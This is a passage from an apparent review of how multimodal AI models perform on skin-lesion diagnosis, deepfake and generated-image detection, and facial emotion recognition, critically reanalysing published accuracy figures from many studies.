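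Overall, GPT-4o named 31% of the lesions correctly both with and without the patient's details, about twice the 14% expected from guessing. It did well on melanoma mostly because it gave that diagnosis so often. The published precision implies that it diagnosed melanoma in about 426 of the 700 images without the patient's details and 343 with them, although only 100 showed melanoma. It recognised fewer than one in five moles.

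Accuracy by class is misleading here. Chetla and colleagues report 85.4% accuracy for actinic keratosis with the patient's details included, but the model found only three of the 100 cases. A program that never diagnosed the disease would score 85.7%, because 600 of the 700 images show something else.

### Does adding dermoscopy help?

Dermatologists trained in dermoscopy normally examine a lesion both with the naked eye and through a dermatoscope. *ChatGPT-4o as a diagnostic tool for skin cancer* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o benefits from having both views. In the first trial, the model received an ordinary photograph of a biopsy-confirmed lesion from each of 90 patients. In the second, it also received the dermoscopic image. GPT-4o named the right disease in 73.3% of cases from the photograph alone and in 66.6% with both images, a difference of six patients that was not statistically significant.

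The percentages by disease fit a group of 59 basal cell carcinomas, 13 melanomas, 11 squamous cell carcinomas (another common skin cancer) and seven cases of lentigo maligna, an early melanoma on sun-damaged skin. Most of the drop came from the basal cell carcinomas, where correct answers fell from 47 to 40. The model got 11 of the 13 melanomas right either way, and none of the lentigo maligna cases.

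All four diseases are cancers or very early cancers, so the results can't show how often GPT-4o would raise a false alarm. It recommended a biopsy for every lesion, which was right for these patients, but a chatbot that recommended one for every mole would be useless.

Block and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4V. Its accuracy at telling malignant from benign lesions was 63.2% with ordinary photographs, 59.2% with dermoscopy and 72.8% with both. They also told the model where on the body the lesion was, and the task was easier than naming the disease. The two studies, with samples of 90 and 125, are too small to settle whether a second image helps.

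### Open diagnosis in hospital patients

The largest test of open diagnosis is a Yale study, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It collected 5,811 cases in which hospital doctors had asked dermatologists for advice, with 46,405 ordinary photographs. Each model gave three diagnoses in free text, and its answer counted as correct if one of them matched the dermatologist's. The team scored a sample of up to 2,000 cases from each dataset.

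GPT-4.1 scored 24.7% on the hospital cases from images alone, and between 32.4% and 48.6% on three public collections of skin photographs. The hospital cases were probably harder, because many were drug reactions and 44% involved a severe condition, compared with under 20% in the public collections. The gap therefore reflects differences in both the patients and the photographs. The public scores are a poor guide to how the model would do on a hospital ward.

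The models did little better at identifying urgent cases, a simpler task than naming the disease. From images alone, GPT-4.1 identified 36% of the severe cases and MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version identified 46%.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the models' errors more to vision than to reasoning. Dermatologists rated the open models' descriptions, and MedGemma's averaged above 4 out of 5 for specific visual detail when the diagnosis was right and below 1.3 when it was wrong. Its general medical statements were mostly accurate in both groups. The conclusion is plausible, but a vague description does not prove that the visual information never reached the model. Wang and colleagues found the same gap between encoder and written answers in SkinVL, a dermatology model, as in MedGemma.

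### When dermatologists disagree

A model with a low score may still be no worse than a doctor. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used 78 cases from SCIN, a collection of photographs that patients took themselves. Three dermatologists had reviewed each case. Dolphin and Knowles scored each dermatologist against the other two, and scored the models against the same two.

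The strictest measure required the top diagnosis to match the other two dermatologists' combined first choice. Gemini 3 Flash did so 29.1% of the time and the removed dermatologist 28.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.8% and GPT-4o-mini 17.1%. On the loosest measure, which counted any overlap between the lists, the dermatologist scored 74.4% and Gemini 68.4%.

The tie on the strict measure reflects weak agreement among dermatologists as much as Gemini's performance. As with the disputed chest X-rays, weak agreement among specialists can hide a difference between readers. The public files don't record which dermatologist gave which diagnosis, so Dolphin and Knowles had to reconstruct it. They could do this for only 78 of 318 suitable cases, and those 78 tended to be less clear-cut, which made the problem worse. With 78 cases, a difference of several points could also be due to chance.

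When dermatologists agree with one another, they can be far more accurate than the models. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, three dermatologists distinguished psoriasis from similar-looking rashes with 100% accuracy, judged against the diagnosis of the dermatologist who had seen the patient. None of the four models matched them, though ChatGPT-5 came closest.

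### When the text outweighs the picture

Patients and doctors usually send a comment with a photograph, and the comment can matter more than the image. *Evaluating the Diagnostic and Treatment Capabilities of GPT-4 Vision in Dermatology* (Pillai, Parappally-Joseph and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study from Calgary of the September 2023 version of GPT-4V. The researchers used 54 photographs of nine common conditions, all classic examples, and wrote one short patient history per condition. GPT-4V named the correct condition for 54% of the photographs. It got eight of the nine conditions right from the history alone, and the score was the same when a photograph was added.

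The only history GPT-4V got wrong described a squamous cell carcinoma. The team then paired this history with a photograph of the same cancer that GPT-4V had diagnosed correctly from the image alone. The combined answer was wrong, so the text appeared to override a correct reading of the image. The history was accurate, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. In two other cases, the model had misread the photograph, but a history it understood led it to the right answer.

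All of this evidence comes from three cases. GPT-4V had recognised only one of the six photographs of squamous cell carcinoma, so that success may have been luck. The model might have failed on a second try even without text.

The Yale data give much stronger evidence that text matters. Jiang and colleagues added the referring doctor's note to the images and separated notes that suggested a diagnosis from notes that didn't. GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.1% to 46.6% when the note suggested a diagnosis and from 23.5% to 32.2% when it didn't. But with the notes, it also got wrong some cases it had got right from the images alone, 23% of them when the note suggested a diagnosis and 33% when it didn't. SkinGPT-4, a specialist dermatology model, got up to 84% of such cases wrong, but it had got very few right from the images to begin with.

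Jiang and colleagues attribute the losses to misleading or incomplete notes. Their figures can't distinguish this effect from ordinary variation between runs, and their comparison is based on whether a note suggested a diagnosis, whether or not the suggestion was correct. A more direct test would give the model the same photograph twice, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one.

Even accurate background information doesn't reliably help the models. When Dolphin and Knowles added the patient's age, symptoms and other details, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on all four measures, but Gemini 3 Flash got worse on all four.

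### General-purpose and specialist models

The Yale study is the clearest comparison of a general-purpose model and a specialist dermatology model on the same images, and the specialist model, SkinGPT-4, did far worse. From images alone, it included the right diagnosis in its three suggestions in less than 2% of cases, compared with 24.7% for GPT-4.1. With the doctors' notes, SkinGPT-4 still reached only 3% to 9%.

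SkinGPT-4 had done much better in its developers' own evaluation. *Pre-trained multimodal large language model enhances dermatological diagnosis using SkinGPT-4* reports consistently accurate diagnoses on 150 real cases, ten from each of 15 groups of skin disease. Chetla and colleagues put the model's accuracy in that work at just over 80%. Hospital inpatients are harder to diagnose, but such a large fall suggests that the original result doesn't carry over to new patients. SkinGPT-4 also builds on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, so its dermatology training had to make up for a much weaker base than GPT-4.1's.

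Specialist models can also perform well. Anriot and colleagues (2026) tested three AI systems, including PanDerm, an image model trained on large dermatology collections. They used 1,117 cases and compared the systems with 652 physicians, who each read 100 cases, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. PanDerm chose the right one of nine categories in 72.2% of cases, compared with 74.2% for dermatologists with more than ten years' experience, ReachMD reports. The average physician scored 65.9%, according to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026).

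PanDerm also correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions. Given its balanced accuracy of 0.82, this implies that it identified about 70% of the malignant ones. The published accounts include no general-purpose model, and GPT-5's scores on HAM10000 come from different lesions and an easier question, so these results don't show whether PanDerm or GPT-5 is better.

### Accuracy across skin tones

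Dermatology datasets contain mostly images of light skin, and several older AI systems performed worse on dark skin. Researchers often test for this gap with Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a Stanford collection of 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. It groups patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), with 208 images of types I–II, 241 of III–IV and 207 of V–VI.

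Researchers tested GPT-4V on the whole collection in October 2023, and it did badly on every group. Its three suggestions included the right diagnosis for 16.8% of the images of the lightest skin, 29.5% of the middle group and 15.9% of the darkest. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but accuracy did not decline steadily from light to dark skin, since it was almost the same for the lightest and darkest groups. The researchers nevertheless described the difference as a drop in accuracy on darker skin.

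With about 200 images per group, such a test would usually detect a gap of ten percentage points in overall accuracy. It is much less able to detect a gap in sensitivity to cancer, because the lightest group has 49 malignant images and the darkest 48. That gap would have to be about 20 to 30 points for the test to be likely to detect it.

In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested GPT-4o on 324 DDI images. They report that it recognised 100% of melanomas on the lightest skin, 29% in the middle group and 43% on the darkest. These percentages come from very few melanomas, as the intervals fit counts of five of five, two of seven and three of seven. Their test found a significant difference between the lightest and darkest groups, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives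 a p-value of about 0.08. Their result for overall accuracy in judging whether a lesion was melanoma, 71% on the lightest skin and 42% on the darkest, is more reliable because it also counts the lesions that were not melanomas.

*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used another collection, Milk10K, to test the model on 92 biopsy-confirmed lesions in each of five skin-tone classes. GPT-5.2 classified each lesion as malignant or not from a dermoscopic image. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

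| Skin-tone class | Malignant lesions | Caught | Benign lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 38 | 78.9% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 48 | 83.3% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 48 | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| 4 | 48 | 37.5% | 45.5% |
| 5 (lightest) | 48 | 47.9% | 63.6% |

Frederickson and colleagues found no significant differences in F1 score between skin-colour classes and concluded that performance was broadly consistent. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the sensitivities. GPT-5.2 caught about 70 of 86 cancers in the two darkest classes and 60 of 144 in the other three, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The usual worry is the opposite, that models miss more cancers on darker skin. Skin colour may not be the cause, since the classes may contain different kinds of cancer, and the gap was much smaller when the model could list three diagnoses.

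So this test had enough cases to detect a large gap between its classes, but it provides little evidence about very dark skin. Milk10K contained only six lesions in its darkest category, and the team merged them into the next one.

Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested two newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all 656 DDI photographs. Gemini was more accurate, but it did worse on cancers in the group with the darkest skin than in the others. Both models raised many false alarms. Under a strict rule that counted an answer as positive if any of its three suggested diagnoses was a cancer, ChatGPT correctly identified 42.5% of the benign lesions as benign and Gemini 22.9%.

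Telling the models the patient's skin type didn't improve their accuracy, and a badly wrong label may have reduced it. Among 97 cancers on the lightest and darkest skin, ChatGPT left the correct diagnosis off its list more often when the prompt gave the opposite skin type. The published statistics are consistent with the correct diagnosis dropping off the list for ten cancers and being added for two, which is suggestive evidence at best.

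## Detecting deepfakes and other generated images

In a deepfake test, a model must judge where a picture came from rather than what it shows, because a fake photograph of a politician can look ordinary. A face swap puts one person's face onto another person's head and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. Reenactment keeps the person but changes the expression or mouth movements, usually to copy someone else's performance. In full synthesis, a generator produces the whole picture, often from a written prompt. Local editing changes one part of a real picture, for example by removing an object.

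A face swap or local edit leaves most of the original photograph intact, so the only evidence may be along the jawline or around the edited object, whereas evidence could be anywhere in a fully synthetic picture.

### Pixel traces and visible flaws

The specialist models in this field are detectors trained on large sets of real and fake images. Many use traces too faint for a person to see. Wang, Wang and colleagues explain in *TextRich* (2026) that a detector called NPR measures how neighbouring pixels relate, because many generators enlarge a small internal image to full size and leave regular patterns. Other detectors look for unusual patterns in how brightness varies at fine and coarse scales.

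A vision-language model can describe the visible flaws in an image. A person can check that description against the picture, which is hard to do with a detector's score. One prompt that Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4V listed ten such flaws, including mismatched irises, irregular teeth, strange hands and inconsistent lighting. They concluded that GPT-4V and Gemini used only visible flaws as evidence. They inferred this largely from the models' explanations, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers. The conclusion does fit how the models work, because shrinking an image and condensing its patches into vectors could easily destroy a pattern between neighbouring pixels.

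Compression and resizing weaken the pixel traces that help identify generated images, and better generators make fewer visible mistakes. Garbled lettering used to be a clear sign in many generated images, but OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 produces receipts and posters with readable text.

### GPT-4V beside trained detectors

Jia and colleagues (2024) ran an early quantitative test of GPT-4V on generated faces. To compare GPT-4V and Gemini with trained detectors, they calculated AUCs from the two models' repeated answers to the prompt about synthesis artefacts. The detectors were trained on 360,000 real images and 360,000 fakes by ProGAN, an older generator. The table shows AUCs for fakes from two newer generators, StyleGAN2 and Latent Diffusion. The processed fakes had gone through compression, blurring, face blending and similar changes.

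| Detector | StyleGAN2 | Latent Diffusion | StyleGAN2, processed | Latent Diffusion, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.772 | 0.795 | 0.887 | 0.898 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| GLFF (trained) | 0.975 | 0.867 | 0.806 | 0.794 |
| Nodown (trained) | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.474 | 0.449 |
| CNN-aug (trained) | 0.965 | 0.586 | 0.532 | 0.524 |

The best of the trained detectors did far better than GPT-4V on unprocessed fakes, but GPT-4V did better on processed ones. GPT-4V also did better on processed fakes than on unprocessed ones, which suggests that the processing itself made them easier to spot. Visible flaws may also survive processing better than pixel traces do, but that would not explain why GPT-4V's results improved. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that face blending and adversarial attacks (small changes meant to fool a detector) add visible damage. Their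 dataset lists processed versions only for the fakes, and these are half the width of the real photographs, so a model could score well just by noticing which pictures looked damaged.

Some of the figures for the trained detectors are also inconsistent. Nodown correctly cleared 81.3% of real faces and caught 0.1% of the Latent Diffusion fakes. Its AUC therefore can't be higher than about 0.81, because nearly every fake scored below the 19% of real faces that it flagged, but the published AUC is 0.971. The two sets of figures may come from different set-ups, so the comparison with trained detectors is only approximate.

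GPT-4V classified about half of the real faces as fake, including those of a baby and people with unusual hair colours or styles. An unusual appearance seems to have made it more likely to classify a face as fake.

### Competitive, or not ready?

Two studies reached different conclusions about newer models. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multi-Modal (Reasoning) LLMs Work as Deepfake Detectors?*, tested 12 models on face swaps and found the best of them competitive with trained detectors, and better on unfamiliar data. Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, tested four chatbots on a wider range of fakes and concluded that none was reliable enough to use alone.

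Ren and colleagues sampled 500 real and 500 fake images from each of three collections: FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and RWDF, a set of deepfakes found in real use. They asked each model to output only the probability that an image was a deepfake or face swap, and calculated AUCs. Only OpenAI's models did reasonably well. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 2 to 7 points on all three collections, but newer versions of Claude and Qwen were no better than older ones, and some models did worse than guessing. Reasoning didn't help. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking sometimes used the scale backwards, giving a low probability of fakery to images it had just described as fake.

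Tariq and colleagues picked 100 images by hand, including some deliberately difficult ones. They asked the chatbots, through their web interfaces, for an analysis, a confidence level and a verdict of real, fake or inconclusive. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, and its last column combines the published rates for all the fakes. GANs and diffusion models are two families of image generator.

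| Chatbot | Real (30) | Face swap or reenactment (30) | GAN faces (10) | Diffusion images (30) | All fakes (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 83% | 77% | 100% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The two studies' results conflict much less than their conclusions do. In both, an OpenAI model was clearly the best and most of the others performed poorly. Ren and colleagues' favourable conclusion describes the best models, while Tariq and colleagues' covers all four chatbots.

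They also judged the models by different standards. Ren and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with two detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors were significantly better on FaceForensics++ itself but fell behind on unfamiliar images. Trained detectors often do badly on such images, so beating them there is a fairly easy test. Tariq and colleagues ran no trained detectors and asked whether someone could rely on a chatbot's verdict. Catching 76% of fakes while rejecting 17% of real photographs is not good enough for that.

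The choice of metric probably matters most. GPT-4o gave mostly high probabilities of being fake to both real and fake images from FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, and mostly low ones to both real and fake images from RWDF. Ren and colleagues attribute this to image quality, since many images in the first two collections are blurred. An AUC calculated within one collection does not reflect this problem, because it depends only on whether fakes score higher than real images from the same collection. A user who treated every image scoring above 0.5 as fake would reject many real but blurry images and accept many sharp fakes.

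The types of forgery explain less. ChatGPT detected 23 of Tariq and colleagues' 30 face swaps and reenactments and 20 of their 30 diffusion images, so including fully synthetic images lowered its score only a little. The prompt may have mattered more. ChatGPT correctly labelled all ten ordinary real faces in that test, which came from FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and a third collection. GPT-4o had tended to give real images from the first two collections high probabilities of being fake when it had to answer with only a number. However, ten hand-picked images are too few to show whether the prompt made the difference.

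The chatbots also erred in different ways, which overall accuracy would have hidden. Gemini scored best on real photographs mainly because it called most images real, and its balanced accuracy was only about 56%, compared with 80% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT, however, accepted generated pictures in a vintage style as real, and did so again when Tariq and colleagues collected more of them.

### Edited images and the DFBench test

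A much larger test, *DFBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), followed in June 2025. It contains 540,000 images: 45,000 real, 15,000 real with AI edits, and 480,000 fully synthetic from 12 open generators. Many of the real images have blur, noise or compression damage, so a detector can't treat poor quality as a sign that an image is fake or real.

Some models showed a strong bias towards labelling edited images as real. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly identified 96.8% of the real images but detected only 1% to 6% of the edited ones, depending on the type of edit. Grok 2 Vision correctly identified fewer real images (78.7%) but detected 41% to 62% of the edited ones. Average accuracy across edited images and a matching set of real ones was 51.7% for Gemini and 70.7% for Grok, compared with 50% for guessing. CnnSpot, a trained detector, scored 50.4%. Edits to a picture's style were generally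 easier to detect than enhancements to a single object.

Wang, Duan and colleagues also built a detector called MoA-DF from three open vision-language models. Each model i gives a probability p_i that the image is fake, and the system answers "fake" unless the total probability for "real" is higher:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≥ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃)

If the three models give scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.35 for "fake", the total for "fake" is 1.70 and the total for "real" is 1.30. The system therefore labels the image "fake", even though two of the three models scored "real" higher. A majority vote would label it "real" because it ignores how confident each model is.

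MoA-DF, which combines three models, scored 97.1% on the edited images and their real counterparts. Used alone, one of the three, InternVL2.5, scored 53.9% before it was fine-tuned on examples of the task and 96.8% afterwards, so combining the models added very little.

### From images to video

The same group's *FVBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 120,000 videos, with fakes from 42 generation and editing models. According to a third-party summary, without training on the task, GPT-4o caught 49.9% of the fully generated videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 71.2%, and InternLM-XComposer2.5, a small open model, caught 93.0%. DeMamba, a trained detector, caught 3.3%.

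These scores don't establish a ranking, because every video in this part of the test was fake and a model that always answered "generated" would score 100%. The same problem applies to the summary's description of GPT-4o as near random. InternLM-XComposer2.5's high score may reflect a tendency to answer "generated" more than skill. DeMamba had the opposite tendency, since it labelled 97.0% of the real videos as real. Fine-tuning brought almost every model close to 100% on generators it had seen in training, but accuracy dropped considerably on unseen ones.

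### Trained detectors and new generators

Trained detectors often fail on new generators because they have learned traces specific to older ones. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that existing detectors performed worse on images from two current generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

NPR was an exception to this failure, with 89% accuracy on the 12,095 receipts, tables, posters and screenshots in *TextRich*, about half of them generated by GPT-Image-2. Four other trained detectors had accuracies of 50% to 58%, as they correctly identified nearly all the real images but missed most of the fakes. NPR's result is impressive because it had never trained on this generator, but the detector was highly sensitive to JPEG compression. The real images also came from existing datasets, so differences in file format or earlier processing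 could have helped it.

Detectors can often use file format as a shortcut for telling real images from generated ones in these tests. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) evaluates detectors with format separated from authenticity, and its own detector, SaySee, did best. SaySee uses what vision-language models learned about generated images in their original training and corrects the scores with measurements on real images, so it never trains on fakes. It beat existing trained detectors on 24 test sets. This suggests that vision-language models can hold more information about authenticity than their written answers show, as they do with other visual tasks. But SaySee also did worse on images from the latest generators.

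### Fewer visible flaws

A general-purpose model has no fixed set of fakes to overfit to, but it still needs to find some sign that an image is fake. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models on portraits from seven of the best generators available in December 2025. Each generator made 50 portraits from the same prompts. The table gives some of the detection rates.

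| Generator | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 76.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 36.2% | 65.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 60.7% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 37.9% | 72.1% | 54.5% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 56.4% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 61.4% | 78.6% | 64.9% |

Images from the newer versions of Google's and OpenAI's generators were much harder to detect than those from earlier versions, but images from the newer Seedream were slightly easier. GPT-5.2 was the best detector, averaging 78.8% across all seven generators, compared with 58.3% for GPT-4o. The main results don't include a separate score for the 50 real photographs, so some of GPT-5.2's lead could come from answering "fake" more often.

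A second experiment removes that doubt by showing the model one real and one generated portrait and asking which is fake. Guessing would score 50% on average, and a tendency to call images fake gives no advantage. GPT-5.2 scored 82.5% overall and 80.0% on pairs with a Gemini 3 portrait. On those pairs, GPT-4o scored 26.0% and Gemini 2.5 scored 21.3%. Scores so far below 50% mean that these two models could tell the pictures apart but usually labelled the real photograph as the fake. Perhaps the generated portraits had more of the features these models associate with good photographs.

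Salamon and colleagues also checked the models' explanations for ten images and found no invented flaws, which they take as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning. This evidence is weak. A single researcher, aware of the risk of confirmation bias, judged the explanations, and a model can correctly describe a blurred background without basing its answer on it.

### Fabricated footage of real crises

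The most demanding recent test, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses video. The team started with 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave nine current generators the first frame and a description of each clip, and the generators produced 16,056 fakes. A person spreading disinformation could do the same with a news photograph. The team saved all the clips with the same video codec and removed the sound, so that differences in encoding or sound couldn't reveal which were fake.

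Seven trained detectors had published AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on older tests, but averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on the nine generators. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, they caught fewer than 8% of the fakes from any generator.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general-purpose model, with an average balanced accuracy of 63.4% on a yes-or-no question. Its accuracy ranged from 74.5% on clips from the open generator LTX to 54.3% on clips from Seedance 2.0. The published figures imply that Gemini caught a little over half of the fakes and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real clips. At those rates, if one crisis video in 100 were fake, only about one in 50 of the videos it flagged would actually be fake.

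GPT-5.5 failed differently, labelling more than 99% of the real clips as real but catching only 3% to 4% of the fakes. When Liang and colleagues asked it for a rating, the ratings separated fakes from real clips nearly as well as Gemini's (AUC 0.62 versus 0.64). Its verdicts were almost useless because its threshold for labelling a clip fake was so high.

The results also support the idea that better generators remove the evidence these models need. Within each generator's output, Gemini caught fewer of the clips that stayed closest to the real first frame. Its detection rate was 14.4 percentage points lower at the upper quartile of closeness than at the lower quartile. This is a correlation, but a related experiment changed the input directly. Vision-language models fine-tuned to detect generated video caught 70.5% of the fakes that one generator made from text alone, 42.7% when the generator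 also received the real first frame, and 28.3% when it received both the first and last frames.

Human reviewers also struggled, recognising 68.6% of the fakes from open generators and 52.9% of those from commercial ones. A detector would be most useful on the 633 fake clips that all five reviewers had taken for real, but Gemini's balanced accuracy fell to 54.7% on these.

Skyra, a fine-tuned model that receives a timestamp with each frame, apparently learned to use a clip's length as a cue. In its training data, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was fake. Skyra caught 33.8% of one generator's clips when their lengths varied and 96.4% when they all lasted about five seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its balanced accuracy across all nine generators fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. The fine-tuned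 models also caught far fewer fakes in a full simulation of social media sharing, with the proportion falling from 46.0% to 1.4%.

Newer general-purpose models may be better at detecting fakes. In *VideoVeritas* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro detected an average of 63.4% of generated videos and Gemini 3 Pro 86.3%, though both did worse on several newer generators. *AVFakeBench* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that process audio and video together, which might give them further clues, and found notable weaknesses in perceiving fine detail.

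### Watermarks

Some generated images carry a watermark that marks them as generated. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image's pixels in a way that people can't see but a dedicated program can detect. A chatbot with access to such a program could correctly identify an image as generated without noticing any flaws in it. The answer would be useful to the person asking, but it wouldn't be a test of the chatbot's visual judgement. This method would also work only on images from generators that add the watermark. A missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is real, because running a generated image through a second generator can disrupt the mark.

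Salamon and colleagues tested whether watermarks help Gemini recognise Google's own images. Images from Gemini's website had both SynthID and a small visible logo, and Gemini identified all of them as generated. When the team cropped out the logo, the rate fell to 90%, so the logo had probably served as a shortcut. When they also disrupted SynthID by partly regenerating the pixels with another image model, the rate returned to 100%.

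They suggest that SynthID may hide some of the flaws that Gemini would otherwise notice. A simpler explanation, which they partly allow for, is that the second image model added or amplified flaws. Testing this would require comparing images from the same generator with and without SynthID, with no regeneration in between. The high rates also call for caution because this comparison included only generated images, so it didn't measure how many real photographs Gemini would have called fake.

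## Recognising emotion in faces and scenes

Emotion labels are much less certain than deepfake labels. A photograph may be labelled "angry" because the photographer asked an actor to look angry, or because most of the strangers who viewed it thought the person looked angry. Researchers seldom know what the person felt.

"Emotion recognition" also covers several different tasks. In picture sentiment, the model predicts whether an image will make viewers feel good or bad, and the image may contain no people. In facial expression recognition, it picks one label for a face, usually from a list of about seven. Micro-expressions are involuntary facial movements that last 1/25 to 1/5 of a second, often while someone is trying to hide a feeling. Action units are coded movements of the facial muscles, such as a lowered brow, and coding them doesn't require judging emotion. In video, the model may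 also receive speech or a transcript, which can reveal more about emotion than the face does.

### GPT-4V on 21 datasets

Lian, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V with Emotion*, tested GPT-4V on 21 public datasets covering six tasks. They compared its zero-shot scores with published scores for supervised systems (specialist models trained on labelled examples). The last column of the table gives the higher of two baselines, guessing at random and always choosing the most common label. All figures are percentages, and the last three rows use an F-score instead of accuracy.

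| Task | Dataset | GPT-4V | Best supervised system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture sentiment | Twitter I (all five annotators agreed) | 97.8 | 88.7 | 66.8 |
| | Twitter II | 88.0 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| | Abstract | 71.8 | 76.0 | 61.2 |
| | ArtPhoto | 80.4 | 74.8 | 53.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets with pictures | MVSA-Single | 61.3 | 75.2 | 55.7 |
| | MVSA-Multiple | 66.8 | 73.5 | 66.7 |
| Micro-expressions | CASME | 36.9 | 73.9 | 40.3 |
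| | CASME II | 14.6 | 81.0 | 40.2 |
| | SAMM | 17.0 | 71.8 | 42.2 |
| Facial expressions | CK+ | 69.7 | 98.7 | 25.4 |
| | SFEW 2.0 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 19.8 |
| | RAF-DB | 75.8 | 92.2 | 38.6 |
| | FERPlus | 64.3 | 91.6 | 35.8 |
| | AffectNet | 42.8 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
| Facial expressions in video | DFEW | 54.8 | 76.2 | 22.8 |
| | FERV39k | 38.7 | 52.6 | 24.8 |
| | RAVDESS | 34.3 | 75.8 | 13.3 |
| | eNTERFACE05 | 33.3 | 61.6 | 16.9 |
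| Video with speech | CMU-MOSI | 80.4 | 81.4 | 51.3 |
| | CH-SIMS | 81.2 | 91.1 | 51.2 |
| | MER-MULTI | 65.4 | 82.9 | 17.9 |

GPT-4V beat the best supervised system on three of the four picture-sentiment datasets, where it only had to choose between positive and negative. Its score on Twitter I fell from 97.8% to 90.7% when the test also included pictures on which only three or four of the five annotators agreed. Some of that drop is probably because disputed labels limit the score any system can reach.

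On faces, GPT-4V did far better than guessing but mostly far worse than supervised systems. It came close only on SFEW 2.0, where the best supervised system scored just 58.5%. Its accuracy was highest for happiness and lowest for contempt, disgust and fear, which Lian and colleagues attribute to weaker agreement among annotators about those three. GPT-4V also made errors because it missed details, such as when it labelled a crying baby in an oxygen mask "neutral".

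For video, the model received at most three still frames per clip. Adding the third frame raised its score on DFEW from 43.8% to 54.8%, which Lian and colleagues take as evidence that it can follow changes over time. A simpler explanation is that a third frame gave it another chance to catch the expression, since GPT-4V tended to answer "neutral" when none of the frames showed one.

GPT-4V's apparent near tie with the best supervised system on CMU-MOSI is almost no evidence of how well it reads faces. With only the transcript, it scored 82.3%, slightly higher than with transcript and frames together. With only the frames, it scored 51.2%, no better than guessing. The frames mattered more on MER-MULTI, where it scored 34.6% from the text, 46.2% from the frames and 65.4% from both.

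GPT-4V's safety checks often blocked these requests, even though the prompts included an instruction to ignore people's identities. Lian and colleagues resubmitted the blocked batches and split the ones that kept failing, so their scores don't reflect how often GPT-4V would have refused an ordinary user. Its best and worst scores over ten runs on SFEW 2.0 differed by 4.6 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-4V and the best supervised system.

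### Muscle movements and micro-expressions

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *GPT as Psychologist?* that GPT-4V was good at coding action units (facial muscle movements) but inaccurate at recognising expressions. They compared GPT-4V with 12 specialist systems on eight action units in DISFA, a set of face videos. GPT-4V had the highest reported average F1 score, 67.3 compared with 65.5 for the best specialist, although its eight individual scores average 68.1. It was the best system on only two of the eight, the lowered brow and the raised cheek.

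The scoring method makes this narrow lead hard to trust. Lu and colleagues counted an action unit as recognised if its code, such as "AU1", appeared in the reply. A reply that ruled out AU1 could count as a detection, and a simple text search for "AU1" would also find "AU12". Lu and colleagues also describe the model's judgements as nearly flawless, which an F1 score of 67 does not support.

Lu and colleagues judged GPT-4V's reading of expressions from a handful of examples, without scores. In one, GPT-4V called a fearful face from RAF-DB natural. Lian and colleagues tested it on 3,068 photographs from the same collection and measured 75.8% accuracy, with fear and disgust among its worst emotions. The fear example fits that pattern, but the model did better on the collection as a whole than the example suggests. Lu and colleagues also report, again from examples, that GPT-4V did better on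 ambiguous faces when it listed the action units before working out the emotion.

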